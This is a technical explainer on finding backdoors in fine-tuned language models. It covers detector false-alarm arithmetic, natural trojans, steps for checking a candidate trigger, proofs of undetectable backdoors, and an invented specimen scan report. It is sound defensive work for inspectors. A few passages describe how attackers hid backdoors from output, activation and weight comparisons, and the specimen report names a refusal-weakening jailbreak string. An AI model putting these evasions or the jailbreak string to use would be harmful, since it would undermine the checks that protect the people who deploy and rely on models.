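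An inspector of a language model may also have a public base model to compare it with. TrojAI trained its early image classifiers from scratch, each from a different random start, partly to make detection harder. It had to fine-tune its language models from public ones because training them from scratch cost too much, and most attackers face the same constraint. If the inspector can identify the base model, subtracting it from the suspect model removes most of what the suspect model learned legitimately. In tests by Petrowitsch and colleagues, this could reveal the payload even when the trigger was a whole topic, which no search over fixed strings could have covered.

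## Reading the result: false alarms, missed backdoors and provable limits

An inspector can't tell from a detector's AUROC or detection rate alone how likely a flagged model is to have a backdoor. That also depends on how common backdoors are among the models the inspector scans, and nobody knows this for public collections of fine-tunes.

### How many flags are right

Suppose 10 of 10,000 fine-tuned models have a backdoor, and a detector catches 88% of backdoored models, as Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner did for fixed replies. If we assume it also wrongly flags 1% of clean models, it will flag about 9 backdoored models and 100 clean ones, so only about 8% of the models it flags will have a backdoor.

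The same calculation in odds is

odds after a flag = odds before × sensitivity / false positive rate

The odds of a backdoor here start at 10 to 9,990, and a flag multiplies them by 88. This raises the probability from 0.1% to 8%, so the flag is strong evidence, but the model still probably has no backdoor. If the inspector already had reason to put the probability at 10%, perhaps because the publisher was impersonating a known company, the same flag would raise it to 91%.

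A second test helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. With the same error rates, it would flag about 8 of the 9 backdoored models and only 1 of the 100 clean ones that the first test flagged, so 89% of the models flagged by both would have a backdoor. But if the second test flags half of those clean models, the figure falls to 14%. It is therefore better to combine tests that use different traces, such as a search for target text and a comparison of weights. In two TrojAI rounds, Reese and colleagues found that combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from one team.

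The 1% false positive rate is also hard to establish. If a detector flags none of n clean models, the highest false positive rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. The last two columns apply this upper limit to the 10,000 fine-tunes.

| Clean models tested, none flagged | Highest compatible false positive rate | Clean models flagged | Share of flags that are right |
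|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 3,926 | 0.2% |
| 13 | 21% | 2,056 | 0.4% |
| 36 | 8% | 798 | 1.1% |
| 300 | 1% | 99 | 8% |

Most of the studies of language models described so far tested fewer than 50 clean models.

### Natural trojans

Some flags on clean models point to real weaknesses. Reese and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies aerial photographs and has learned to associate playing fields with schools. An army could build a football pitch on its base to make the network label the base as a school. The learned association would be a natural trojan, because nobody planted it.

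The TrojAI test team first picked out the clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had flagged as backdoored. These made up 4–14% of the clean models in nine of the first 12 rounds, and 3% or less in the other three. These percentages alone don't show that the models had anything in common. If four detectors each flagged 10% of clean models independently, at least two would flag the same clean model about 5% of the time.

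There is better evidence that the errors share a cause in how the models were trained. In one image round, the misjudged models had usually undergone stronger adversarial training, which makes a network harder to fool with small changes to its input. In one text round, half of the misjudged models came from just one of the 11 datasets, a set of grocery reviews. But many correctly judged models had the same settings, and the team didn't establish that the misjudged ones contained natural trojans.

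The team then searched for patches that worked like triggers, using the traffic-sign classifiers from the last image-classification round. Large patches often worked on both clean and backdoored models. Small patches on the sign, which resembled the planted triggers, never worked more than 80% of the time on clean models, while planted triggers almost always worked. In backdoored models, some small patches exceeded 80%. When the search started from a class that a planted trigger affected, 73% of these patches produced the planted target.

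For classifiers like these, a small patch that works nearly every time is good evidence of a planted trigger. A plain black patch on the sign sometimes worked too, so an inspector should also test a black patch of the same size in the same place.

A patch search can't find every natural trojan. In a classifier of satellite images, the error rate for military sites showed a statistically significant difference between pictures taken from 8 to 9 in the morning and those taken at other times. With large samples, even a small difference can be highly significant, so this result doesn't show that an attacker could exploit the difference.

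There is much less evidence about natural trojans in language models. Reese and colleagues describe them as harmful behaviours that come from biases or accidental patterns in untampered training data, but their experiments measured only models' attention to planted triggers. In two backdoored Gemma 2 models, each trigger received more attention in the model trained on it than in a clean model. These experiments don't show how common natural trojans are in language models, so an inspector still needs clean models as controls.

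### From a candidate to evidence

If a scan returns a candidate trigger, the inspector can test it directly, starting with the cheapest check.

1. **Reproduce the effect on held-out inputs.** The inspector fixes the candidate, its position and the definition of success, then tests it on inputs that the search didn't use. The same inputs should also run without the candidate and with random strings of the same length. If the payload appears on 46 of 50 prompts with the candidate, 1 without it and 3 with random strings, the effect is real and specific.
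2. **Repeat the test on the base model and on clean controls.** A high rank in a scan isn't enough, since Petrowitsch and colleagues found two apparent detections that also appeared in their controls. The candidate has to switch the behaviour on in the suspect but not in the others.
3. **Rule out a general jailbreak.** The inspector tries the candidate on unrelated models. If it makes them misbehave too, it probably exploits a common weakness. The curvature ratio of Hughes and colleagues may help to choose which candidates to examine first.

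| Where the candidate produces the behaviour | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only in the suspect | A planted backdoor, or something the fine-tuning taught for a legitimate reason |
| In the suspect and clean fine-tunes, but not the base | A side effect of fine-tuning, such as weaker refusals |
| In the suspect, the clean fine-tunes and the base | A natural trojan, or a backdoor already in the base |
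| In unrelated models as well | A general jailbreak, or an ordinary response to the words |

The first row still requires judgement, because a company might train its model to answer in a fixed way when a prompt contains a product code, and this would give the same test results as a backdoor. The inspector has to find out whether the publisher disclosed the behaviour and whether it could do harm. In the other rows, the model may still be unsafe to use, but the inspector shouldn't accuse the publisher of planting a backdoor.

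### What a clean scan covers

An inspector can verify a hit but has no equivalent way to verify a clean scan. In the example with 10,000 fine-tunes, a clean result lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,200, assuming the detector catches 88% of backdoors. If the backdoor instead uses a topic trigger that the detector catches 10% of the time, the probability falls only to about 1 in 1,100.

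Sensitivity can also fall when a trigger works less reliably. Reese and colleagues tested TrojAI detectors on backdoored models that the organisers had left out because their triggers were too weak. On question-answering models, the median drop in AUROC was less than 0.05, even though most of the triggers worked poorly. But on 12 language models whose triggers all succeeded less than 95% of the time, four detectors that had scored 1.00 on the official test varied widely, and the worst did little better than guessing. Twelve models are too few for precise estimates, but the results show that a perfect score on strong backdoors doesn't guarantee a good score on weaker ones.

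An attacker who knows the detection method can hide a backdoor from parts of it. Petrowitsch and colleagues hid backdoors from comparisons of outputs and activations by penalising the model during training for giving the payload's words extra probability on clean inputs, but comparing weights still detected them. Rearranging the network's hidden units, or training only the layers that read from the residual stream, hid the backdoors from the weight comparison but not from the others. It is therefore sensible to compare weights as well as outputs and activations, although an attacker might be able to combine the evasions.

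A scan report should state its coverage in terms like these:

| | Often covered | Often not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A fixed string in a tested position | Topics, dates, writing styles, scattered words or combined conditions |
| Payload | A fixed reply, or a behaviour the inspector measured | Varied outputs and behaviours nobody thought to measure |
| Model size | Sizes at which the method has caught planted backdoors | Larger models, especially for weight statistics |
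| Attacker | Someone who didn't expect this method | Someone who trained against it or edited the weights directly |

### Backdoors that no efficient inspector can detect

Better scanners can't close all of these gaps. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. They prove that the company can keep a secret key that lets it change the decision on any application by altering the application slightly, and that the bank can't detect this.

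"Undetectable" has a precise meaning here. Let Train be the honest training procedure and Backdoor the dishonest one. For every inspection algorithm D that runs in polynomial time,

|P[D(model from Train) = 1] − P[D(model from Backdoor) = 1]| ≤ negl(n)

Here n is the security parameter, which sets the strength of the cryptography, and negl(n) shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in n. Any efficient scanner would therefore flag honest and backdoored models at almost the same rate. In the black-box version, D can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. In the white-box version, D has the complete model, including its architecture and weights (*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, 2024).

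The black-box result holds for any classifier if secure digital signatures exist. No amount of ordinary testing can then clear a model, though the backdoor might still be visible in the weights. The white-box result is much narrower. Goldwasser and colleagues prove it for two simple kinds of network that rely on randomly chosen features, assuming that certain problems about lattices or about finding hidden structure in random data are hard. The attacker runs the prescribed training on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

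Khilar cites later work that extends white-box undetectability to pretrained image networks, and notes that these results all assume the attacker constructs the weights. They mean that an inspector can't certify a checkpoint from an untrusted publisher as free of backdoors, and Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone using such a model has to accept the risk. The results don't prove that a particular language-model fine-tune contains an undetectable backdoor, or that a backdoor planted by ordinary poisoning would be hard to find.

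### Defence and learnability

An inspector may do better with a suspicious input as well as the model. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an ordinary function f from a class F and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F that differs from f at x* but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
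4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed probability of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε))

VC(F), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the class is by the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. Θ means "up to a constant factor". If VC(F) is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, the chance of losing is on the order of 0.1%. If ε is one in a thousand, the formula guarantees nothing better than guessing.

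The winning strategy is to learn several new functions, each from a small sample of the suspect function's outputs, and take a vote among them on the suspicious input. A sample will rarely include a point that the backdoor changed, so the new functions should give the original output. Reese and colleagues describe a related method as one of TrojAI's most successful when labelled models were scarce. The method trained "student" models to imitate the suspect model and looked for discrepancies between them.

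Christiano and colleagues prove that a class of functions can be defended with limited computing time if it is efficiently learnable. They also prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that the class of all reasonably small logical circuits is not efficiently defendable, because an attacker can scramble a circuit so that a defender with limited computing time can't tell what it hides.

For a fine-tuned checkpoint, these results are relevant to monitoring inputs rather than scanning the model before use. Because a large language model is an extremely flexible function, the guarantee would cover only backdoors that change its output on a tiny share of inputs. The results also assume that the trigger is chosen at random, which is an even bigger limitation because real attackers choose their own. Christiano and colleagues say that allowing attackers this choice would make an undetectable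 backdoor too easy to insert.

### Why poisoned data may be different

Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker can't get this kind of protection by poisoning training data. Every backdoor contains a rule V that determines which inputs are triggers. If the attacker plants the backdoor with poisoned examples, the network has to learn V from those examples. Anyone with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn V too.

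Formally, let S be the attacker's labelled examples, and let B check whether the payload appears when the trained model receives x. Then

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is itself a learned copy of the rule, and

P[h(x) ≠ V(x)] ≤ max(ε₁, ε₀)

where ε₁ is the share of triggers on which the backdoor fails and ε₀ is the share of other inputs on which it fires. A reliable backdoor is therefore a learnable one, and if a rule is too hard to learn, poisoning can't plant it.

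Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. The first rule depended on a single number. With 10,000 triggers, the attacker's model identified triggers with 86–94% accuracy, and a defender with the same amount of labelled data reached 85–93%. The second rule combined all 16 numbers in a way that is hard to learn. Both sides did no better than guessing on it, even though the attacker's model had memorised most of its training examples.

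The argument requires the defender to have representative labelled examples of triggers, which an inspector usually lacks. Kaneko also says the argument is about reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. In one experiment, the defender instead got examples by running PICCOLO, the trigger search for text, on the backdoored model. This worked as well as true labels when the trigger was one or two strings, but when the trigger required ten strings together, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search was also given the payload's exact text, which made the task easier than a real inspection.

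The argument doesn't cover poisoned examples optimised to hide the trigger, such as the altered pictures in Saha and colleagues' attack, or weights that the attacker edits directly. It is most reassuring when an honest developer trained the model on data that someone else had poisoned. When the publisher is the suspect, the inspector can't rely on the argument, because the checkpoint alone doesn't show which method the publisher used.

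### A specimen scan report

The model and all the numbers below are invented. The inspector wants to use a downloaded model to draft replies to customers.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Suspect | A full fine-tune with 8 billion parameters; file hash recorded |
| Base model | Named by the publisher; hash matches the original developer's release |
| Missing | Training data and training settings |
| Controls | The base model and five clean fine-tunes on customer-service text |
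| Known backdoors | The inspector planted 20 in copies of the base. The scans caught 9 of 10 with fixed replies and 2 of 10 with topic triggers. |
| Search for target text | Highest score 0.41; clean fine-tunes 0.30–0.46 |
| Scan for memorised text | No candidate made answers to unrelated questions noticeably more alike |
| Comparison with the base | Weights and outputs both pointed to "refund", "ticket" and "delivery", as in the clean fine-tunes |
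| Candidate | "priority override", from a look-up of strings that weaken refusals |
| Held-out test | Complied with 54 of 200 harmful requests with the string and 6 without it |
| Same test elsewhere | With the string, 48 of 200 for the base, 42–60 for the clean fine-tunes, and 38 and 52 for two unrelated models |
| Reading of the candidate | A general jailbreak; not evidence of a planted backdoor |
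| False alarms | None of the five clean fine-tunes met the criteria for a hit, which is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 45% |
| Finding | No evidence of a backdoor with a fixed string trigger and a fixed reply. The scans say little about topic triggers. |
| Not covered | Date triggers, insecure code, weak backdoors, backdoors already in the base, and attackers who trained against these scans or edited the weights directly |
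| Probability of a backdoor | Not stated, because the share of backdoored models among similar downloads is unknown |
| Decision | Use for drafts that a person reviews. No access to payments or customer records. Log prompts and replies, and repeat the scans after any update. |
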